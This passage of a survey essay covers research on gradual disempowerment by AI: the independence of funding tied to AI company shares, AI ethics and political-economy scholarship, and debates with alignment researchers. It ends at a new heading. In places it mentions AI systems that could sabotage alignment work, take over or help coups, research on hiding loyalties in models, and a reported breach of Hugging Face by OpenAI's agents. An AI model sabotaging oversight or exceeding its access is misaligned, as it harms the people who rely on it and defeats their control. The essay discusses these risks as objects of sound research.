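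If the share price halves, the budget halves too, but new grants fall by 83%. A young field such as the study of gradual disempowerment would suffer most, because it has few existing grants to rely on. The foundation could limit the cut by basing its budget on the average value over three years, which would leave $21.7 million for new grants in the first year after the fall. It could also sell its shares early and buy other assets.

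Swings of this size are realistic. In September, OpenAI sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. The cut to $1.25 trillion lowered the value of its foundation's stake by $39 billion, about as much as Berger forecasts for a year.

The reason for the fall also matters. If the share price fell because AI was less useful than investors had hoped, research on its social effects would be less urgent. If it fell because of a terrible accident, researchers would lose money when the public most needed them. If it fell because of a new tax on AI profits, the foundation would have a financial reason to regret funding any research that supported the tax. A tax that lowered the share price by 10% would cost the foundation in this example $5 million a year.

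### Who chooses the questions?

A company can shape what people know without changing any results, by funding research on some questions and not others. This has been a concern in medicine for decades. Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed the evidence in "The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda" (2018) and found that companies tended to support research on products they could sell.

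Anthropic's research fund has this problem because the company decides which policies are promising enough to evaluate. Its choices won't necessarily favor the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested taxing "relevant companies" to pay for a basic income. But a researcher who wanted to study whether governments should break up large AI companies would probably do better to apply elsewhere.

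The clearest reported conflict over publication was at OpenAI. In December 2025, WIRED reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left in recent months, partly because they felt the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. One was Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the large study of ChatGPT use. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company.

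Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a staff memo that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them, because it was itself putting AI into the world. A spokesperson told WIRED that the team did rigorous work, including on disruption, and that OpenAI had widened its scope since hiring a chief economist.

The claim that OpenAI held findings back came from unnamed people, so it is weaker evidence than Cunningham's message. Kwon's answer is reasonable for a company, but it doesn't help outsiders learn what the economists found. University researchers with a grant are better protected than employees if their contract lets them publish without the company's consent.

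### Independence by permission

Even a researcher who takes no money from a company may need its data. Before the 2020 US election, Meta let 17 outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected people's politics. Meta didn't pay the academics, who registered their plans in advance and had final say over the papers, but its employees handled the raw data. In a 2023 *Science* article titled "Independence by permission", Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, wrote that the work was rigorous but shouldn't be a model for future research.

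A year later, another team pointed out that Meta had used emergency measures against misinformation during one of the experiments, which compared Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one. The usual feed may therefore have looked better than it normally was. Outside academics with full control over their text could still miss a change the company had made to the feed they were studying.

Anyone who studies chatbots faces the same difficulty. Tianyi Alex Qiu's team faced it with WildChat, and a grant from OpenAI wouldn't have helped them unless it came with access to the training records.

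### The next grant

Funders can influence researchers without asking for anything. In 2017, the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, parted ways with Barry Lynn and his team after he publicly praised a European fine against Google, a major donor. Its president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, said that Google had nothing to do with the decision and that Lynn had been uncooperative. But the New York Times published an earlier email in which she warned him that he was putting other people's funding at risk. If her account is right, Google made no threat, but concern about its money still led her to warn Lynn.

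There is less public evidence of this in research on AI risk. Some nonprofits have asked in strategy meetings what Coefficient Giving would think of their plans, which is natural when one funder gives at least ten times as much as almost any other. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large investment round, in 2021, so money from AI shares was funding some of this field well before the IPO.

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how highly investors value those companies. One of her examples is Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient and helped investigate the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Her argument applies better to future funding than to that grant, since the fortune behind Coefficient's main funder, Good Ventures, came largely from Facebook. But she identifies a risk that ordinary conflict-of-interest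 rules miss, because a researcher could depend on Anthropic's share price without ever applying to Anthropic.

### Would two Coefficient Givings be better than one?

If donors with new AI wealth gave it all to Coefficient, they would benefit from its experienced staff. Some people in the field think the donors should instead build a second funder of the same size. With one dominant funder, a grantee's survival can depend on a single program officer, and the whole field can miss what that officer misses. A scandal or a bad investment could also end all of the funding at once. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the staff of its Future Fund resigned and warned that they couldn't honor many of the grants they had promised.

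The case for concentrated funding is that a large funder can act fast and take risks that a committee of small funders would avoid. For instance, it can give $36 million to a research group before anyone knows that a breach will need investigating. Experienced grantmakers are also scarce, so a new foundation might hire Coefficient's staff and end up with the same opinions.

Speed, though, comes from needing few people to agree, and two large funders could each work that way. A better objection to adding funders is that each one gives harmful projects another chance to find support. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of backing an odd but valuable proposal and a 5% chance of backing a harmful one. If five funders decide independently, the chances that at least one backs each proposal rise to 67% and 23%. That trade-off is good for surveys of civil servants or an index of human influence,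 which are unlikely to do much damage. It is worse for research on how to hide loyalties in AI models, where funders should consult each other.

A second funder helps much less if both funders' money comes from the same shares. A fall in the share price could force both to cancel grants at the same time, even if they disagree about every proposal.

### Which safeguards work?

An arm's-length board, whose members the company can't remove, protects against interference in the choice of projects, but only if the company can't get rid of the board some other way. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker kept an independent board to look after its social mission. Fortune (2026) describes how that arrangement ended. After years of political disputes, including boycotts in 2021, Unilever removed the brand's chief executive and later spun off its whole ice cream business.

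Zinner (2026) writes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic would own the Public Benefit Fund, so the fund would be only as independent as the company's board unless it had its own trustees.

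Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the results, makes it harder to bury or reinterpret a bad outcome. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials paid for by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. After registration became standard, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same years, but a drop that large suggests registration had an effect. Preregistration wouldn't have helped with the questions that Meta never allowed anyone to study.

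Open data would let critics rerun an analysis, but nobody should publish millions of private chatbot conversations. A public body could hold the records and let approved researchers analyze them under supervision, as statistical offices already do with tax data. The AI company would still decide which records to hand over unless the law required disclosure.

Mixed funding has the most encouraging precedent. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution in the United States, has received its core funding about equally from the government and car makers since 1980. Its board is independent of both. When industry disputed two influential studies linking polluted air to early deaths, the institute had a new team reanalyze the data. In 2000, the team largely confirmed the original findings. A similar institute for AI could take half its budget from companies and half from a government,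 so that it could survive if share prices fell or a minister became unhappy with it.

Independence also depends on how the money is paid. In October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 nonprofits, which are free to use any company's AI or none (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). These terms are unusually generous, but only a few of the recipients had also been funded in the previous round, so a nonprofit that wants a second grant has reason to worry about getting one. An endowment would remove that worry. If Anthropic gave its $200 million to an independent institute that spent 4% a year, the institute would have $8 million annually for as long as it existed. Researchers who expect transformative AI within a few years would find that rate of spending far too slow. They might do better with five years' funding paid in full at the start,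 which a funder couldn't withhold over an unwelcome finding in the second year.

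## Which AI ethics and political-economy scholars study the same loss of control?

In late 2020, Timnit Gebru was co-leading Google's AI ethics team when managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take the Google authors' names off it. She objected, and her employment ended within days. Google said she had resigned, but Gebru said she had been fired. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with money from foundations, including Ford and MacArthur.

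Gebru is one of many scholars in AI ethics, law and political economy who study how AI shifts power but rarely use the term "gradual disempowerment". Most of them think that people are already losing control to companies and officials, and that fairly simple software is enough to cause this. Power has become a central subject of AI ethics, and the November volume of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report* (2026) is subtitled "Power, Fracture, Resistance".

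These scholars had some early contact with the people who worry about structural risk. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argued that the ambition to build machines that outperform people in one field after another tends to concentrate resources and decisions in "an engineering elite". One co-author, Kate Crawford, had co-founded the AI Now Institute, and the acknowledgments thank Andrew Critch and Allan Dafoe.

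### Power without better technology

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, makes the broadest case. Its report *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". An employer, landlord or government agency picks the system, and the people it is used on often can't inspect it, appeal or opt out. In 2024, for example, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software collects confidential data from landlords and recommends rents. Landlords use it for more than three million homes, so a tenant who moves to escape a high rent may find that the next landlord uses it too.

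Most of the evidence in *Artificial Power* consists of cases like this one. Critics of the industry chose them, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

Kulveit and his co-authors assume that institutions drop people because AI does the work better or more cheaply. Brennan and colleagues think institutions may drop people even when AI does neither. Their main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led for the Trump administration in early 2025. They think it doesn't matter whether DOGE really used AI, because the promise of automation helped to justify dismissing staff and gathering data from across the government. The Social Security Administration lost 12% of its workforce, and callers reportedly waited more than four hours. But DOGE had to rehire some of the people it had fired, which suggests that agencies still depend on their staff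 while the software is bad.

The tax evidence fits the disempowerment argument less well. American states have been giving up tax revenue to attract the AI industry rather than living on its profits. At least 32 states subsidize data centers. Indiana's sales tax exemption for electricity would cost about $1.7 billion over fifty years for a single large site. These states still rely on taxes from their residents, but they have less to spend on those residents, and companies can threaten to build elsewhere.

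Brennan and colleagues think states give in too easily, because few places have the right costs, climate and safety from natural disasters. The AI Now Institute's *Research* page lists a toolkit from April 2026 for state and local governments that want to stop the expansion of data centers. This may be the institute's most useful idea for anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, because a town can refuse a building permit whether or not anyone needs its workers. According to headlines on the institute's *Press* page, Mayor Zohran Mamdani backed a major expansion of New York's data center moratorium at an assembly the institute co-hosted in October 2026.

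The institute's view of the technology has held up less well. In June 2025, Brennan and colleagues called AGI a "mythology" that attracts investment, and wrote that AI had no profitable uses in sight. They gave Anthropic's value as $61.5 billion, and the company was worth about 24 times that when it went public in November 2026. This makes their flat dismissal hard to defend, although a high share price doesn't rule out a bubble. Their argument about power doesn't depend on that dismissal, because they also say that if anyone did build AGI, power would become even more concentrated in the companies that already control the data and computing.

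### Needed, but not powerful

DAIR tries to let the people affected by a technology do the research themselves. For the Data Workers' Inquiry, which began publishing in 2024, DAIR researchers and German partners paid content moderators and data labelers to investigate their own workplaces in countries such as Kenya, Venezuela and Syria. These workers, who prepare the material companies use to train AI, described low pay, distressing content and little chance to bargain.

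Katie Wells and Funda Ustek Spilda found something similar in care work. They interviewed 29 nurses and nursing assistants for a 2024 report on apps that fill hospital shifts. Some of these apps let workers bid against one another for a shift. Wells later joined the AI Now Institute, which published a second part of the report in April 2026. In June she testified before a House subcommittee (recorded on the institute's *Policy Brief* page).

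Data & Society has studied home care workers paid through Medicaid, the American health program for people on low incomes. Congress required states to track the workers' visits electronically, partly to prevent fraud. Alexandra Mateescu found in 2021 that faults in the tracking apps could cost workers pay, and that disabled clients felt watched in their homes.

Nurses, home care workers and data labelers are indispensable but have little say. This complicates the 2025 argument by Kulveit and his co-authors, which relies on institutions' need for people, though they never claimed that being needed was enough. Being needed gives workers leverage only if they can collectively refuse to work, which is harder when an app makes them compete for each shift. If organization matters this much, people could lose most of their influence at work long before machines can do their jobs, and unions and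 labor law could preserve some of it for longer.

The same researchers want the public to have a say before anyone buys a system. Brennan and colleagues describe how a school district in Lockport, New York, used state grant money to buy facial-recognition cameras. The board made the decision at a sparsely attended meeting in late summer, and the head of the teachers' union said nobody had consulted them. Local organizing, lawsuits and legislation eventually defeated the system, but rejecting it earlier would have taken far less effort. Data & Society's AI Civics project, which Humanity AI funds, could help people step in sooner. It held a public evening at the New York Public Library on November 6, according to ISOC LIVE's *How AI Civics Can Build Public Power Over Tech* (2026), though such events don't give the public a vote on contracts.

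Gebru's criticism of AGI is partly an engineering argument. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), she and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued that nobody can properly test a system that is meant to do everything. Engineers can test X-ray-reading software on X-rays with known diagnoses, but they have no such test for a machine that should do whatever anyone asks. Gebru and Torres would prefer that developers build narrow systems for defined tasks. They also trace the pursuit of AGI to eugenics, a more contentious claim. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites their paper among works that question the motives and scientific standing of claims about AGI.

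Narrow systems would be easier to test, but they might not do much to prevent gradual disempowerment. A thousand narrow programs, each doing one job more cheaply than a person, could replace people as thoroughly as one general system.

### Who has the right to decide?

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who founded a research lab on machine intelligence at the Australian National University, asks when it is legitimate to govern people through algorithms. He says power over people includes affecting their interests, limiting their options and shaping what they believe or want. He judges that power by what its holders use it for, how they use it, and whether they have any right to it.

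Suppose a social media company uses AI to remove threats of violence, makes few mistakes and offers a fair appeal. Although its purpose and procedure are good, it may still lack the authority to set the rules of public debate, because its users never chose it to do so.

Lazar's argument gives people a reason to object to losing influence even if they are comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues mostly stress how badly things could end, but Rose Hadshar imagines voters who get rich under a few oligarchs and suffer no hardship. By Lazar's standard, these voters have still lost something, because they no longer authorize the people who rule them. His argument is about what legitimacy requires, not how likely such a future is.

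In 2025, Lazar, Sayash Kapoor and the legal scholar Noam Kolt warned that AI agents run by the big platforms would increase those platforms' power over their users, and called for agents that users control. An agent that books all your travel could steer you toward hotels that pay its maker, and you would never see the alternatives. In November 2026, the Open Markets Institute, which Barry Lynn set up after New America parted ways with him, similarly warned in *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* that agents could concentrate both market and political power in a few companies.

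Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, make a case close to the 2025 disempowerment argument. In "How AI Destroys Institutions", posted in December 2025, they argue that AI weakens courts, universities and the press by eroding expertise, cutting decisions short and isolating people from one another. An institution could decline in this way without losing any staff. For example, a judge who signs rulings drafted by an AI keeps her job, but her court may stop having the arguments that used to reveal its mistakes. The paper's title is stronger than its evidence, since many newspapers were in trouble long before people used chatbots.

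Political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that institutions will ever do without people. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they argue that even AGI won't produce a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, the central premise of the 2025 argument is false, though the nurses' case shows that an institution can still ignore people it needs.

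### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it.

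Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person who has to approve every decision either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less careful competitor. This is almost exactly the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations have better options, such as regular audits, alarms that call in a person when something looks odd, and actions that staff can reverse. They expect market forces to encourage such controls, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes.

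Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and came out ahead, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the Uber crash to show that competition leads companies to take risks. Both readings can be right, since Uber suffered in the market only after somebody had died.

Markets penalize mistakes less reliably when the harm falls on someone else. Epic, a medical-records company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the tool missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor use this failure to help explain why organizations adopt complex AI slowly in dangerous settings. But Brennan and colleagues report that hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool without checking Epic's claims about its accuracy. That counts against the idea that AI must be shown to work before anyone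 trusts it with important decisions.

The essay also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, treats the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already wrong or soon to be. The forecasting prediction looks unlikely to hold for long, since bots have now tied with professional forecasters in Metaculus's comparison. The persuasion prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, which the British experiments on political opinions didn't test.

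Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that people may lose control of organizations even if organizations keep control of AI. They list inequality, mass surveillance, concentration of power and democratic decline among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology. They liken these to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks, but place more blame on ordinary capitalism and less on attackers. They also doubt that the result would be existential.

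They also oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies, because this would concentrate the market further. Wide access also has critics. Downloading a free model doesn't give a school its own data center, and Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, points out that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first to sign a July 2026 letter in favor of models that anyone can download.

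### Are bottlenecks a problem or a protection?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on how capable AI could become. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think people and organizations will set the pace of change. Their new nonprofit, STABL, plans to study whether AI can automate AI research, how AI disrupts labor markets, and how institutions could reform.

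Narayanan and Kapoor call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. Resilience means the ability to cope with unforeseen effects, which *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* contrasts with trying to predict or prevent every harm. For example, they would counter AI-written phishing emails by improving filters and training staff instead of restricting the model that writes them.

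STABL's approach could conflict with the aim of keeping people influential. Kapoor and colleagues describe regulation, professional norms and political resistance as bottlenecks that limit what AI can do. They value institutions as a source of stability, but want to reform them so that AI's benefits arrive sooner. They ask, for instance, whether computer simulations could speed up drug testing. But a bottleneck is often a point where somebody can object. If simulations replaced trials with human volunteers, patients would get drugs sooner, but doctors and volunteers would lose their chance to object. That trade may well be worth making for a cancer drug, though it would be much harder to justify for a criminal court.

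### Where they differ

| | Who gains the power that people lose? | Is the harm present or future? | Does it take very capable AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society | Companies, employers and government agencies | Present | No |
| Lazar | Whoever runs the algorithms and platforms | Present, and likely to grow with AI agents | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | People and organizations that use AI for their own ends | Both | No |
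| Kulveit and colleagues | Perhaps an elite at first, but eventually no human at all | Mostly future | Yes, AI that outcompetes people at most tasks |

The disagreement over who gains power affects the choice of remedy. If companies are gaining it, a government can tax them, and using antitrust law to break them up would help. If competition is taking power from everyone, antitrust might do little, because the smaller companies would be under the same pressure to replace their staff.

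### One benefits office, four studies

Michigan spent $47 million on software to detect fraud in unemployment claims and switched it on in 2013. The software generated fraud accusations against more than 60,000 people, and about 70% were wrong. People had to repay benefits, with penalties of up to four times the amount. The state finished its own review in 2017, separating cases by whether any official had been involved.

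| Who decided | Cases | Wrong | People wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| Software and an official | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

Officials may have seen different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much they helped. But even with a person involved, nearly half the accusations were false.

AI Now or Data & Society would start by interviewing the accused. They would also read the contracts and find out who had wanted the system and who profited from it. DAIR might pay some of the accused to run the study. This kind of research is good at finding harm that is missing from official figures, such as a family that lost its home over a false accusation.

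Narayanan and Kapoor would look at the software and the checks on it. They would probably ask why no audit caught the errors, and why the state took people's money before anyone had confirmed the fraud. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

Lazar would ask whether the state could justify its decisions to the public as well as to each claimant. Officials can't do that if they don't know why the software accused someone.

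A researcher following Kulveit and colleagues would ask what would have happened if the software had worked perfectly. With no false accusations, there would have been no scandal and no lawsuits, and the agency could have run with far fewer staff. If the legislature later cut benefits to almost nothing, hardly any caseworkers would be left to object, delay or talk to a reporter. The researcher could compare states over several decades to see whether those that automated their benefits offices became less responsive to claimants and voters.

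Benefits offices are worth studying because the economy doesn't currently need many claimants' work. How a government treats them may suggest how it would treat everyone else in the same position. The comparison is imperfect, since claimants can still vote and many will soon be working again.

Citizens' votes don't guarantee them much control. Dutch tax officials used an algorithm that counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, years after the first accusations, but the prime minister's party won the election two months later.

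## How does the field relate to alignment research and AI ethics?

Most people who study gradual disempowerment came from alignment research or AI governance, but AI ethics has produced much of the evidence about institutions that already ignore the people they serve. Alignment and ethics researchers seldom write papers together, and they disagree about priorities. Some alignment researchers think structural risk can wait, and some ethics researchers think talk of future catastrophe helps the companies that cause harm today.

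### Who writes with whom?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the split between AI safety and AI ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences since 2020 and searched them for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact". They then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers, of which 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords and 9.5% both.

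They then took the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and linked any two who had written one together. About 83% of the links were between authors in the same community, significantly more than when they shuffled the community labels at random.

The 83% is uncertain because Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they sorted authors to get it. By the keyword count, 51% of these authors were "mixed", meaning their papers matched both kinds of keyword. Under that count, a purely safety author could never have a link to a purely ethics author, because the paper they shared would make at least one of them mixed. The 83% must therefore come from a looser way of sorting authors, and another way might give quite a different number.

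They also argue that contact between the communities depends on a few brokers. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, account for 58% of the shortest co-authorship chains joining the two sides. But that share was still 53% after they shuffled the labels, so most of the concentration comes from the network's hubs, whatever subject they work on.

The gap looks smaller in another of their results. Within five links, 17% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher can reach each other, compared with 24% of safety pairs and 15% of ethics pairs. So an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to reach a given safety researcher than another ethics researcher.

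The data exclude journals, preprints and reports, where most work on structural risk appears. They also exclude the 2025 ICML conference, which included the conference version of the disempowerment paper. People can also read each other's work without writing papers together.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by main subject, with a narrower definition of safety that leaves out general reliability. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers, 1,213.

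Structural risk is a small subject in both AI safety and AI ethics. The categories closest to it make up about 2% of safety papers and 3% of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 confirmed safety papers, 46 were mainly about systems of several AIs, policy or strategy. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 110 were mainly about labor, surveillance and policing, or AI in the public sector.

### Can it wait until alignment is solved?

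Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, they have to keep control of the future while AI outcompetes them at nearly everything. Jan Kulveit liked the summary but warned in a comment that the phases overlap. States and companies already shape how people build AI, for instance by making researchers feel a patriotic duty to win a race, and the researchers may overestimate how much of this they control.

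Tom Davidson argues for waiting in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. By the time a coup or an AI takeover is visible, it may be too late to respond, but a gradual process would give people time to understand it and far better AI to help them. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment at over a hundred times human speed. They would probably either fix the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which is the familiar takeover scenario.

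For comparison, a commenter on Mowshowitz's post imagined a small group in 1990 that had foreseen the fake news and democratic decline of 2020 and had $100 million a year to spend. It is hard to say what the group should have spent it on.

The best reply is that a gradual process can end suddenly. David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he expects people to lose influence slowly until much of the military runs on AI, and then to lose the rest quickly, perhaps in a coup. Anyone who waited for clear warning signs would then have little time to act. One of his co-authors has said that gradual disempowerment interests him partly because it makes an AI takeover more likely, much as racing between companies does. On this view, even someone who cares only about takeovers has a reason to study gradual disempowerment now.

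Duvenaud doesn't ask funders to move money away from alignment. He thinks research on sudden betrayal by AI is still underfunded, and that gradual disempowerment has fewer projects ready to start. The two may also need different skills, so an economist who takes up gradual disempowerment might not have worked on alignment otherwise.

### Would aligned AI solve it for us?

Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, thinks AI that truly represented people would largely protect them from losing power, because it would tell them where events were heading if they asked. Shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their power, so they would vote against changes that threatened it. This requires only self-interest and good advice, not a broad agreement among rivals. He still worries that some people would use AI to seize power from others.

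John Wentworth thinks the right kind of alignment would solve gradual disempowerment directly. He wants AI to be "corrigible", by which he means that it works as an extension of its user, more like prosthetic legs than servants who carry you. He admits that research on this is still at the conceptual stage.

Kulveit answers that even prime ministers and chief executives mostly serve the institutions they lead. He imagines a citizen whose AI warns her that people are losing control and that the government needs massive reform. The AI then says it can't help her bring about that reform, because doing so would be illegal and other AIs loyal to the government are watching. Duvenaud calls good advice from aligned AI the biggest reason for hope, but he similarly worries that governments will keep fully obedient systems for themselves and leave everyone else with restricted ones.

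Greenblatt and a defender of the paper argued over a simple model in which two teams of people and AI compete, and only the more powerful team survives. Team A tells its AI to win, while Team B tells its AI to win and keep Team B's people in charge. The defender expects Team A to survive, but with its people no longer in control.

Greenblatt replied that B's AI could compete just as hard and leave only the final use of the winnings to B's people, so the condition would put B at almost no disadvantage. He also had B start at a random point between three months behind and three months ahead, since real competitors are rarely level. B then wins 48% of the time if keeping people in charge delays it by three days, 33% of the time if the delay is a month, and never if it is three months.

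How much people slow their team down by staying in charge depends on what "in charge" means. Approving every decision slows the team a great deal, but Greenblatt has in mind people who only decide how to spend the profits, which hardly slows it at all. The risk is that owners who no longer understand the decisions may not notice when the business stops serving them.

Duvenaud is unsure whether rivals find it easier or harder to cooperate when they all become smarter. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a treaty. They might also rush to make threats they can't take back, or the weaker ones might refuse any compromise for fear that a clever agreement would ruin them later. Peter McCrory reports that stronger models get better deals from weaker ones, which suggests that this fear is reasonable. Researchers could study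 the question now by having AI agents of different strengths negotiate over a shared danger.

The San Diego workshop in December 2025 included both people who expected alignment to be easy and people who expected it to be hard. Raymond Douglas, one of the organizers, found the tension between the two groups one of the more productive at the workshop. He also noticed that participants seemed to become more hopeful when they saw others working hard, and less hopeful when they thought about the problem themselves. If he is right, the better mood after the workshop is weak evidence that anyone had made progress.

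Most AI experts have probably never followed this debate. Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the basic safety idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. The respondents fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Gradual disempowerment fits neither view, because each tool could remain controllable while most people lost influence over its use.

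### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

In 2023, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, recounts that discussion of existential risk had by then reached the White House and Downing Street. Ethics researchers thought this discussion took attention and money from people whom AI was already harming, and that it suited AI companies because they would rather discuss a future superintelligence than their current products.

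Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the first complaint on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential stories made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In every group, participants thought the immediate harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

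The only hint of distraction came in the second of the three experiments, where people who had read the existential stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests, and the effect disappeared in the larger third experiment.

The experiments tested readers, who can easily worry about two things at once. The results may not apply to a foundation with a fixed budget or a regulator with a small staff, which has to choose what to prioritize. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the effects on funding and regulation as an open question.

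The figures from Silva and Oduro give mixed evidence about institutions. Ethics papers rose from 4.6% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.0% in 2025, so safety didn't push ethics out of these conferences, though nobody knows how much ethics would have grown without competition from safety. But most of the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control, and none for discrimination. The exceptions are NVIDIA and Cohere.

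Silva and Oduro object more broadly that the definition of safety determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe. Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. The gap between 11% and 78% is partly due to their coding, which doesn't count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. But few safety papers are about catastrophe either, with only 28 on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined. Most of the rest study how models work internally, attack them or train them to behave.

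The complaint about companies is harder to test. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue that critics would have to show that companies steer public debate toward future risks, that existential-risk talk causes this, and that present harms get less attention as a result. They doubt the first claim, because companies also talk a great deal about immediate harms that could hurt their brands. But they accept that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

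Mowshowitz argues in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that concern about one danger usually strengthens concern about others. This is plausible for structural risk, where the same measure can address more than one concern. For example, a city that makes officials review automated benefit decisions protects today's claimants and keeps people involved in how the institution runs. The claim is less plausible when the remedies conflict, as when safety advocates want to restrict powerful models to a few companies that ethics researchers want to break up.

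The complaint about companies applies only partly to gradual disempowerment, since corporate lobbying is one of its mechanisms. But the concept has another weakness, which is that if competition is taking power from everyone, a company that replaces its caseworkers with AI can say it had no choice. An ethics researcher would answer that somebody signed the contract for the system and that a regulator can fine them.

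### People who work on both sides

Atoosa Kasirzadeh has done more joint work than anyone else in this field. In 2022 she co-wrote "Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models" with a group including Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, and Abeba Birhane, an ethics scholar. They published it at FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability. Silva and Oduro later used the paper to define ethics research, which helped mark the boundary between ethics and alignment.

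*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar, reviews mostly peer-reviewed safety research and finds that it covers many kinds of risk over the whole life of an AI system. They want people to see AI safety as part of ordinary technology safety, without dismissing existential risk. This view would make it easier for ethics researchers to take part, but it doesn't settle which risks funders should prioritize.

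The International AI Safety Report 2026 has the widest range of contributors. Besides Kasirzadeh, Douglas and Duvenaud, they include Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who study AI-enabled coups, and Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and Daron Acemoglu, who expect ordinary institutions to matter more than superintelligence. Kasirzadeh and Duvenaud also both worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*, which proposes designing AI and institutions together.

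The two fields now also share a venue, the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Its proceedings include the paper by Roytburg and Miller, who note that even the conference's call for papers puts safety and ethics in separate tracks. At FAccT in 2025, Juana Catalina Becerra Sandoval and Felicia Jing drew on the history of road safety to argue that communities should help define AI safety. Papers like theirs are rare. Of the 254 papers about race that Silva and Oduro found, only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

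### What each side could lend the other

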